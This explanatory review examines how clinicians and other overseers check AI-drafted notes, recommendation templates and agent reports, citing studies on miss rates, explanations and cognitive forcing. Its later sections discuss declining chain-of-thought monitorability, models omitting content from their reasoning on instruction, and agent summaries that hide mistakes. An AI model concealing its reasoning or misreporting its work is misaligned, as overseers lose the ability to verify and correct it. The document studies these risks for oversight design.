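AI systems also draft replies to messages that patients send through hospital websites, known as patient portals. A language model reads the message, sometimes with parts of the patient's record, and writes an answer that the clinician can edit, send or discard. These replies are ordinary prose, so studies of them show how well clinicians review AI text but little about required fields.

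### When filling a field costs nothing

Suppose a doctor listens to the lungs of the patient with the cough but says nothing about them aloud. The note needs a physical exam section, but the transcript doesn't mention the lungs. The model could leave the section empty, write "not stated" or write "lungs clear". Topaz, an outside expert quoted in The Hospitalist, warns that AI scribes can document only what someone says aloud and tend to fill gaps with plausible language.

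A busy doctor may leave a field blank to save time, and the blank shows the reader that something is missing. A model isn't under the same time pressure. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note that their system needs almost no extra resources to write longer summaries, while clinicians may have learned to be brief to save time. Their system writes SOAP notes using constrained decoding, which limits the model's output to text that fits a set structure. This guarantees that every section appears, but not that its contents are true.

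Models sometimes add details that a type of document usually contains, even when the source doesn't include them. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found 11 summaries with invented follow-up appointments and seven with invented advice about when to return to hospital. In 15 others, the model had guessed at text that was blacked out in the original note, filling in "headache", for example.

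The same thing happened in a stricter format outside the clinic. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) used a 2024 model to draft safety summaries for applications to test new drugs. Such summaries often give the highest dose that caused no harm. The model assigned this value to some laboratory-dish experiments, where it doesn't apply. It also left out a required analysis of the doses every time. Eser and colleagues define that omission as a critical error, yet report finding none.

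Mistakes like these read as smoothly as the correct text around them. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that fluent writing makes automation bias worse, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

### Omissions, inventions and wrong details

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and checked 356 of its drafts for errors. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The table counts ratings of 4 and 5 as serious.

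| Type of error | Drafts affected | Serious | Share of these errors that were serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 | 11% |
| Invention | 41 (11.5%) | 9 | 22% |
| Real information wrongly included or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 | 15% |

Omissions were the most common type of error, but invented details were twice as likely to be serious. One draft left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and a third attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) contained a serious error.

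These figures include only the errors that physicians noticed while reviewing their own visits. The true number of omissions may be higher, because to notice one, a reviewer has to remember something that isn't on the page. *For the record*, a 2026 review, gives the same explanation for why omissions are hard to spot.

The mix of errors also depends on the task and the equipment. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video and sound to record patients' medications. Of 2,160 entries, 46 were wrong, and only 10 of those were omissions. Nine of the rest were incorrect dates of birth, which a clinician could easily check. A more dangerous error was "nil known" under allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns. Like "None found" in the nitrofurantoin template, that entry looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

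Errors and corrections are also more common in some sections of a note than in others. Vedadi and colleagues found that clinicians wrote better "objective" sections than the AI did, although raters preferred the AI's notes overall. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits to AI scribes' drafts. About 40% involved tests or procedures, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses, with some edits counted in more than one category. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg". Some edits don't fix errors, since clinicians also add detail or change wording to suit their specialty.

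### People and models filling the same fields

*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a person with three language models at converting 49 written ultrasound reports into a form with 185 fields. The reports were on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. An expert had checked the correct answers.

The best model filled 86.0% of fields correctly, and a clinical research assistant filled 98.4% correctly. On average, the model got about 26 fields wrong per report and the research assistant about three. The models were small enough to run on a hospital's own computer, so the strongest models of 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes.

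The model did best on fields with a strict format, getting 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers correct. Accuracy was only 80.0% for free text and 77.3% for fields with a fixed list of options, where the model had to interpret negatives and match different terms for the same finding. These percentages average about 78% across the whole form, so Li and colleagues must have calculated the overall 86.0% differently, but the differences between field types are large.

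Most of the person's errors broke the rules of the form, and few came from misunderstanding the medicine. A common one was to read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not enter them in the three separate fields provided. Software can catch that kind of error, but not a change from "no nodule seen" to "nodule present", because both are valid entries.

Li and colleagues therefore suggest letting software check dates and measurements while people concentrate on the fields that need interpretation. A reviewer would then not have to read all 185 fields with equal care. But the best model got less than 65% of fields right on a few reports, so a reviewer who relied on its average accuracy would sometimes be badly misled. Telling the model which seven fields mattered most raised accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%.

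The form also had a code for "not mentioned". In the cough example, such an option would let the scribe distinguish healthy lungs from lungs that nobody discussed. Li and colleagues did not test the models without the code, and they don't report how often a model filled in a field that should have been marked "not mentioned". For some fields, they scored "not detected" and "not recorded" as the same answer, although the two mean very different things to a doctor.

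Direct tests of a "not stated" option in clinical notes are hard to find. A fair test would have the model draft notes from the same transcripts with and without the option, then count how many invented details the option prevented and how many facts the model wrongly marked as "not stated". The second count is needed because a model that used the option too often would invent fewer details but leave out facts that were in the transcript.

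### What reviewers catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients by asking 20 primary care doctors to review 18 drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise the urgent signs of a blood clot, and a reply that treated a dangerous complication of a child's diabetes as a stomach bug.

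In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts containing four errors in total. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have judged those doctors careful.

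The experiment doesn't show how the same doctors would have done without a draft, and some might have missed the signs of a clot anyway. The experiment also gives no false alarm rate, so we can't calculate d'. Doctors may be less careful in a simulation than with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials needed to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were wrong, and if errors are rarer in practice, doctors may watch for them less closely.

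Vedadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied how doctors review a structured note written by AI. The AI interviewed patient actors by text, without giving medical advice, and then wrote a SOAP note with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A doctor read the note beside the transcript, edited the note and decided whether to send the advice. For comparison with the AI, two groups of clinicians conducted the same interviews and wrote notes under the same rules. The study used 60 invented cases.

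About 12.5% of the AI's notes contained invented or misremembered details, compared with 21% and 14.3% for the two human groups. A qualitative analysis found that the overseeing doctors were consistently able to correct these errors. They also saw a clinically important reason to change the plan in half of the AI's notes. But when independent doctors compared the notes before and after editing, they found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans. Many edits only shortened the text, and Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the usual ways of rating notes work poorly for AI drafts.

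In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), editing seemed to make notes slightly worse in some ways. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first from scratch and then by editing an AI draft. The notes covered six set components, such as test results and future plans. Three other doctors rated the notes out of five without knowing who had written them.

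| | Written by a doctor | AI draft | AI draft edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The doctors probably cut some useful details to shorten the notes. The losses were tiny, and in an analysis of only the first time each rater saw a draft, editing significantly affected only conciseness. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors removed the false description, and the least experienced left it in. Six other drafts omitted something. Song and colleagues do not report how often the doctors restored the missing items, but they found that the doctors' own notes left out the same items 58% of the time.

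These results resemble Khoobi and colleagues' finding that readers' changes to an AI-filled radiology template reduced its accuracy. Review can still help when a draft is poor. *For the record* cites evidence that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, which may be easier to notice than invented information in a fluent sentence.

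None of these experiments varied the format that reviewers saw. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that limiting the AI to SOAP notes and prepared messages may have reduced its errors, but they had no free-text version for comparison. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* varied the instructions and the models, and the quality of the notes changed. This result shows that a scribe's instructions affect its notes, but the study did not test whether a different layout would help reviewers catch the remaining errors.

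### Does editing decline over time?

The Davis physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in their notes and left 14.9% of notes untouched. They found no risky errors in about two-thirds of the drafts they checked, so light editing doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. But one physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%, a gap that differences in the drafts can't easily explain.

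*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found that four of 207 clinicians made no changes to the everyday or medical terms in any section. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that clinicians added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none. This is consistent with omissions being the most common error, but it could also mean that clinicians were better at adding what they remembered than at removing what was false.

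*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced an AI scribe's wording, they added expressions of doubt more often than they removed them. Guo and colleagues give the example of "due to" becoming "likely due to". In the cough case, an unedited "cough due to viral infection" would give the next doctor less reason to consider ramipril as the cause.

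Aslim and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how physicians' use of AI notes changes over time. Compared with their first month, physicians were about five percentage points more likely to keep the AI's notes after two to five months and 12 points more likely after six to 12 months. They also accepted more of the text unchanged after the analysis adjusted for differences between physicians and months. The raw acceptance rate stayed roughly level, at 80% to 90%, but it covers only the notes that physicians kept, and they kept the AI's note in just 29% of sessions.

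Aslim and colleagues interpret the trend as physicians learning to work with the scribe, for example by structuring conversations so that it produces better notes. The vendor may also have improved its software during the study, or physicians may have checked less as their trust grew. Acceptance rates can't separate these explanations, because all of them lead to fewer edits. A hospital could test whether physicians are checking less by adding deliberate errors to a few drafts each month and tracking the share they catch, with a safeguard to remove any they miss.

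*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians, gives some support to the less comfortable explanation. Respondents said they checked 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. They may have concentrated on the riskiest passages, which would be sensible if they could identify them.

### Time, burnout and quality

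AI drafts can save clinicians time. Song and colleagues found that a draft cut the median time for a discharge note from 69.5 to 32 seconds, although the doctors had already written up the same cases an hour or more earlier. Savings in routine practice look smaller. NEJM Clinician describes a study of 8,600 clinicians in which those who adopted a scribe spent about two minutes less on records per hour of patient care, compared with the roughly one hour that primary care doctors had been spending. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafted replies save about 20 seconds each.

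Small time savings may still matter to a tired doctor. Vedadi and colleagues cite early evidence that AI scribes reduce burnout, and a clinician who isn't typing can focus more on the patient. A doctor who finishes notes during the day rather than late at night may also review them better.

Much of the time saved may go into seeing more patients. Aslim and colleagues found that physicians with access to the scribe had five or six more appointments a month and about three more visits billed as highly complex. They report that output rose by about 20%, but their figures, 35 extra units of work on a base of 226.8, give 15%. They argue that the extra complexity reflects care that physicians delivered and had previously recorded too briefly. That is plausible, but unlike Berdahl and colleagues, who studied emergency departments, they did not compare the notes with what happened in the visits.

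Evidence on the quality of AI notes is conflicting. The emergency doctors' notes in Seoul scored below the AI's drafts, and *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. But in a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits, and Respiratory Therapy's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* reports that the AI notes were consistently worse. The human standard differs between these studies, since a doctor who spends about a minute on a discharge note in a busy department is easier to outperform than a clinician who can concentrate on a recording.

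### Automatic proofreading

Another AI system can check a draft before or after the clinician does. Abridge's software compares each claim in a note with the transcript and rates how well the conversation supports it and how much harm it could do. It then corrects or removes a flagged claim, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In the company's own tests, it detected 97% of unsupported claims, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. A check like this could catch "lungs clear" in a note if nobody mentioned the lungs, but it cannot restore a finding that the doctor never said aloud.

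Checkers can also find errors in reports written by people. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed 64 errors in 100 Chinese reports. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, found 84.4% of them after seeing six example reports and 60.9% without them. Two groups of trainee radiologists found 51.6% and 53.1%, and more senior radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%. On 800 real reports that no senior doctor had yet reviewed, the model found 117 true errors, and 56.5% of its alerts were correct.

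A checker's alerts are much less reliable when errors are rare. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tested 1,000 reports from a hospital database after excluding any that doctors had marked as wrong. When a model did everything in one step, it flagged 192 reports, and only 6.3% of its alerts were correct. In a three-step version, a small model extracted the findings and conclusion, then a larger one listed possible errors and re-examined each of them. This reduced the flagged reports to 88 and raised the share of correct alerts to 15.9%, while the number of real errors found stayed between 12 and 14.

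The three-step checker raised about 74 false alarms per 1,000 reports and DeepSeek-R1 about 113. DeepSeek-R1's alerts were still far more likely to be correct, because the reports it checked had roughly ten times as many detectable errors. If a hospital used either checker on reports with few errors, radiologists would probably dismiss most of its alerts, and they might get into the habit of dismissing the correct ones too.

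Both checkers read only the text, so they can detect that a report describes a bone fragment in the left hand and then concludes that it is in the right, but they can't detect a fracture that the radiologist never mentioned. Neither study tested whether radiologists read a report less carefully when a checker raises no alerts.

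## Explanation and evidence fields beside an AI recommendation

Proposed templates for AI recommendations usually include a field for reasons, which is meant to help an overseer notice when the system chose badly. But a wrong answer can come with convincing reasons, and a system can write reasons that had nothing to do with its choice.

### A biased model with its reasons on display

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. In 2022 and early 2023, 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians rated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

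The clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. Three of those predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation for each prediction. This was a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

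Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table adds the changes that Jabbour and colleagues report to that baseline.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Accurate model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the accurate ones raised it, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost. That gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), although the upper end of the range would be useful. The heatmaps raised accuracy by similar amounts with both models, so there is no sign that they helped clinicians tell good predictions from bad ones.

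However, a heatmap is a poor explanation because it marks a place on the image but leaves the clinician to work out why that place mattered. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would have been much easier to reject. The result is therefore stronger evidence against heatmaps than against written reasons.

Other studies of medical images have also found little benefit from explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the explanation was added. The second increase was not significant and may have come from seeing the scans a third time.

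The reviewers rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and some of those eight measured opinions instead of accuracy. In one, 118 people without medical expertise found counterfactual explanations the easiest to understand and the most satisfying. Counterfactual explanations show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. But as with structured radiology reports, satisfaction is weak evidence that people would catch more errors.

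Researchers can test whether people read the reasons for a recommendation by keeping the recommendation and replacing its explanation with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of ten cases in which researchers shuffled the factors given in support of each insulin dose without telling the clinicians. Ten cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a larger test would show whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence.

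### One prescription under three designs

The nitrofurantoin case shows how the alternatives differ. The AI used a kidney result of 61 from March and overlooked the October result of 22, which rules the drug out.

In the usual design, the doctor sees a recommendation with reasons: "Nitrofurantoin. Lower urinary tract infection, no known allergies, eGFR 61 on 3 March." The doctor then judges whether the reasons support the drug. These reasons do if the March eGFR result still holds. If it doesn't, the doctor will catch the error only by questioning whether the result is current.

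Evaluative AI, which Miller proposed, gives evidence for and against several options and recommends none of them. The same system might produce this table:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin | A common choice for this infection | Unsuitable if kidney function is poor (eGFR 61 on 3 March) |
| Cefalexin | Usable at a lower dose if kidney function is poor | More likely to disturb the gut's normal bacteria |

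The doctor now has to choose a drug, and the choice depends largely on the patient's kidney function, which is a good reason to open the laboratory results. But the old number is still in the table, and a doctor who trusts it will choose nitrofurantoin here too.

Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think at the moment of decision, as the SLOW checklist tried to do. In one version, the doctor decides before seeing the AI's answer. For example, the doctor opens the record, finds the kidney result of 22 and enters cefalexin. The screen then shows that the AI chose nitrofurantoin, and the doctor can compare the evidence for each drug. If the doctor also forgot about the kidneys and entered nitrofurantoin, both would be wrong, but the AI's agreement would look like independent confirmation.

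Deciding first also takes the most work, because the doctor makes the whole decision before getting any help. With the Leeds program for abdominal pain, doctors also had to do much of the work before getting advice.

### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared cognitive forcing with ordinary explanations. Participants recruited online saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement but was wrong for a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognise the right ingredient.

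Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or click a button to see it. Another group worked without AI. The analysis covered 199 people.

The table shows how often participants identified the ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the paper's averages, so it is approximate.

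| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Across all meals, forcing made no difference to overall accuracy, because participants also rejected slightly more good suggestions.

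They did become somewhat better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. If following a wrong recommendation counts as a miss and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, d' rises from about 0.2 to 0.5. Both values are low. An overseer with a d' of 0.5 who rejected 5% of correct recommendations would catch only about 13% of the wrong ones.

This is weaker evidence for having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation than people sometimes assume. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the benefit may come from any interruption. The experiment also did not include suggestions without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

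The people who trusted the AI most, or most wanted to use it again, tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose a design by surveying its staff could therefore choose the less safe one. Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others. On the harder measure of choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

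### Arguments for and against each option

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluative AI on a legal task. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires people who report illegal content to an online platform to explain why they think it is illegal. Ordinary users often struggle to match a post to the right law.

The 450 participants, all living in Germany, each reviewed an invented social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. For each illegal post, they had to choose the relevant legal provision and fill in a structured explanation. A third worked without AI. Another third had conventional AI support, which highlighted one provision and gave a short reason. The remaining third saw arguments for and against the possible provisions, with none selected.

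For everyone with AI support, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. In a "near-miss" error, the AI favoured a provision close in meaning to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. In an "overbreadth" error, it favoured a related provision that was too broad, and in an "out-of-scope" error, an irrelevant one. In the evaluative version, the AI gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision, so this design could also mislead people.

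The researchers tested six hypotheses.

| Hypothesis about evaluative AI | Result |
|---|---|
| People choose the right provision more often when the AI is wrong | Supported: 74.0%, compared with 46.0% for conventional AI |
| Their wrong choices are legally closer to the right one, with a smaller benefit for out-of-scope errors | Partly supported |
| When the AI is right, people are as accurate as with conventional AI but slower | Slower: median 236 seconds, compared with 204. Equal accuracy not established: 82.0%, compared with 86.7% |
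| People write better reasons of their own | Not supported |
| Some kinds of AI error do more damage than others, and evaluative AI limits it | Supported for accuracy, but not for the quality of people's reasons |
| Fewer people demand excessive removals or send reports to the wrong place | No reduction in removals. Nearly everyone misrouted out-of-scope cases, so that part was untestable |

The effect on wrong advice is large, and greater suspicion alone does not explain it. If a correct choice despite bad advice counts as a catch and a wrong choice despite good advice counts as a false alarm, d' is about 1.6 for evaluative AI and 1.0 for conventional AI. The comparison is slightly inexact because evaluative AI gives no recommendation to reject.

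Near-miss errors did the most damage, and evaluative AI helped most against them. This is encouraging, since overseers are least likely to notice plausible mistakes unaided. Sekwenz and colleagues write that evaluative AI did better for all three kinds of error, but the odds ratios in their model imply little or no advantage for out-of-scope errors.

Whether evaluative AI is better overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with conventional support, it raised people's accuracy by 28 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 4.7 points when the AI was right. The loss could be due to chance, but if it is real, people would be equally accurate with either design when about one recommendation in seven is wrong. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, people would be right about 85% of the time with conventional support and 82% with evaluative support. Evaluative AI could still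 be the better choice if missing an error did much more harm than needlessly rejecting good advice.

Two trained raters scored each written explanation for its legal content and depth of reasoning. The scores did not reliably fall when the AI was wrong, even though accuracy with conventional support dropped from 86.7% to 46.0%. A platform employee reading those reports could not have identified the wrong decisions from the quality of the reasons.

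Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that the form may be partly responsible. It required everyone to mark the elements of the offence and quote evidence, which could have raised all the explanations to a similar standard. If so, the required fields improved how the reports read without making their conclusions more reliable. The experiment had no version without those fields, so it could not test this.

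### Independent review with a table of reasons

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals and research papers. As a forcing step, a human reviewer must complete an independent assessment before seeing the AI's. The software then displays the two side by side and highlights the differences. The AI's assessment has a fixed format, with a table for each criterion containing a justification, excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy or guideline.

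The excerpts make some mistakes easy to find. If the AI gives a paper a low score because it "reports no sample size", the reviewer can follow the reference to check. If the paper does report one, the reviewer can mark the reasoning as wrong, and the software logs the correction.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one simulated review of a research paper. They did not test whether it helped reviewers catch more errors. They say the table lets reviewers verify claims without redoing the evaluation, but under their procedure reviewers have already done the whole evaluation themselves. Any reduction in work would have to come from another source, such as replacing a second human reviewer. The table may still help settle disagreements.

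### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

All of these designs rely on text that the AI wrote. A language model writes one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what comes before it. If a template puts the recommendation first, the model has already written "nitrofurantoin" when it reaches the field for reasons. The reasons it writes there can't have influenced that choice and only have to fit the drug.

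When a model writes its reasons before its recommendation, the reasons can affect the recommendation. A model that has just written "eGFR 61, but the result is seven months old" is more likely to look for a newer result. DOCUEVAL lets users choose either order, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the two orders. Software can also have the model write its reasons first and still display the recommendation at the top.

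Strict formats can also limit a model's reasoning. Under constrained decoding, which Vedadi and colleagues used for their AI's SOAP notes, a model can work through a problem only if the template provides space for it. In 2024, some researchers found that models did worse on reasoning problems when they had to answer in a strict format, but critics who repeated the tests with better instructions found no such loss. In some of the original tests, the model had put its answer before its reasoning, which alone could explain a drop.

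Those tests used models that are now obsolete. Many current models write out a long chain of thought (their working in ordinary language) before they fill in the first field. The strict format does less harm to these models because they have already worked through the problem. But the model may have reached its answer before it starts the form, in which case the reasons field is a summary written afterwards, wherever it appears in the form.

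A chain of thought may omit factors that drove the answer, even when it is written before the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls such reasoning an incomplete representation of the process behind a model's answer, but still useful for safety. Researchers can check for omissions by changing one detail of the input. For example, an AI might diagnose pneumonia in a patient aged 82 and cite a cough and a fever. If changing only the age to 62 changes the diagnosis, then age influenced the answer and the stated reasons omitted it. A hospital could run this test on its own system without access to the model's inner workings.

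According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, one reason to expect written reasoning to be informative is that models cannot reach the answer without it on some tasks. That reason is becoming weaker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

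In one test, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. The best earlier model tested solved problems that would take about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes across a wider range of tasks. Its researchers had not expected models to reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

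Choosing an antibiotic takes a doctor a few minutes, so a model like this could probably do it without writing down any reasons, although times for mathematics problems don't translate directly to medicine. The text in the reasons field might then play no part in the decision. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without written steps to better pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers are unlikely to give up better pretraining.

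AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. A reasons field is only a few lines long, so it would be easy to leave something out of it. But the models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

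### When checking costs less than redoing

A reason can be useful even if it did not produce the AI's answer, provided the overseer can check it. If the reason given is a kidney function result, such as "eGFR 61 on 3 March", the overseer can use the laboratory system to check whether it is correct and whether a newer result exists, without knowing how the model reached its answer. The overseer cannot check "Kidney function considered and judged adequate", because it is a claim about the model's reasoning.

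An explanation should therefore help when checking it takes less work than doing the task again. Fok and Weld, whom Sekwenz and colleagues cite, similarly argue that explanations rarely help people improve on an AI's answers, because they rarely let people verify those answers.

Suppose 5% of an AI's prescriptions are wrong. A doctor who works out each prescription from scratch takes five minutes per prescription and catches 95% of the errors. A doctor who compares the AI's cited evidence with the patient's record takes 20 seconds and catches 60%.

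| In one hour | Redoing the task | Checking the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions reviewed | 12 | 180 |
| Wrong prescriptions among them | 0.6 | 9 |
| Errors caught, on average | 0.57 | 5.4 |

Checking the evidence catches over nine times as many errors per hour as redoing the task, but it misses a larger share of the errors in the cases checked. If verifying the explanation also took five minutes, the doctor would do better to ignore it and redo the task.

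This helps explain the experimental results. To judge whether a heatmap highlights the right part of an X-ray, a clinician has to interpret the X-ray, which is most of the original task. The arguments in the legal experiment probably saved participants much more work than they created, because few people could have researched German criminal law on their own, and reading the arguments added about half a minute.

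However, people can miss errors even when an explanation is easy to check. In the experiment with meals, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could have compared the list with the photograph in seconds. Yet with ordinary explanations, only 8% found the right ingredient when the AI had missed it. Nothing in the list drew attention to the missing ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent.

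Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that citations and structured responses can make a model seem more authoritative. They also suggest that people may accept an answer without checking it when they lack the time or capacity to process everything a task demands. Six fields of reasons could therefore be worse than one if the overseer has time to check only one. The step-by-step records that AI agents produce could cause the same problem, since they can run to many pages.

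A template's designer can make checking easier by asking for evidence that someone can look up, with its date and a link to the source. For nitrofurantoin, the software could fill in the latest kidney result directly from the laboratory system instead of leaving that field to the AI. The overseer would then see "eGFR 22, 12 October" beside a recommendation based on an eGFR of 61. But if the designer did not foresee that a fact would matter, an overseer may check every cited fact, find them all true and still miss the one that the AI left out.

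## Reports written by AI agents about their own work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a folder of files, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Someone might go to a meeting while an agent compares the prices of museum passes. Unlike a doctor reviewing an AI scribe's note, who was present for the conversation, a person who comes back to the agent an hour later has seen none of the work and depends on the agent's report of it.

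An agent's fullest report is its trace. In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser, the trace contains the agent's plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots and a final answer. An overseer could in principle reconstruct the whole job from the trace, but few people read that much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work instead of reviewing it in full.

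Most people start with the agent's summary, which can hide a mistake in the work. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that reports finding a product that meets every condition, although it never applied the right filters and missed another product that qualified. A link to the shop's website may not expose the mistake, because the page can open without the settings the agent used.

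### Small errors in a long trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how the format of an agent's report affects the people who check it. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents or knew how they worked.

The study began with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. Participants ran three tasks at once, as many of them expected to do in real life. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits in a year.

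Suppose a daily ticket costs $40 for each of the two adults and $30 for the older child, the younger child enters free, and the family's passes cost $300 in total. Over four days, the passes save 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) − 300, or $140. If the agent can't find the older child's price and guesses $20, it reports a saving of $100. The guess is easy to miss because the arithmetic is correct and $100 is plausible.

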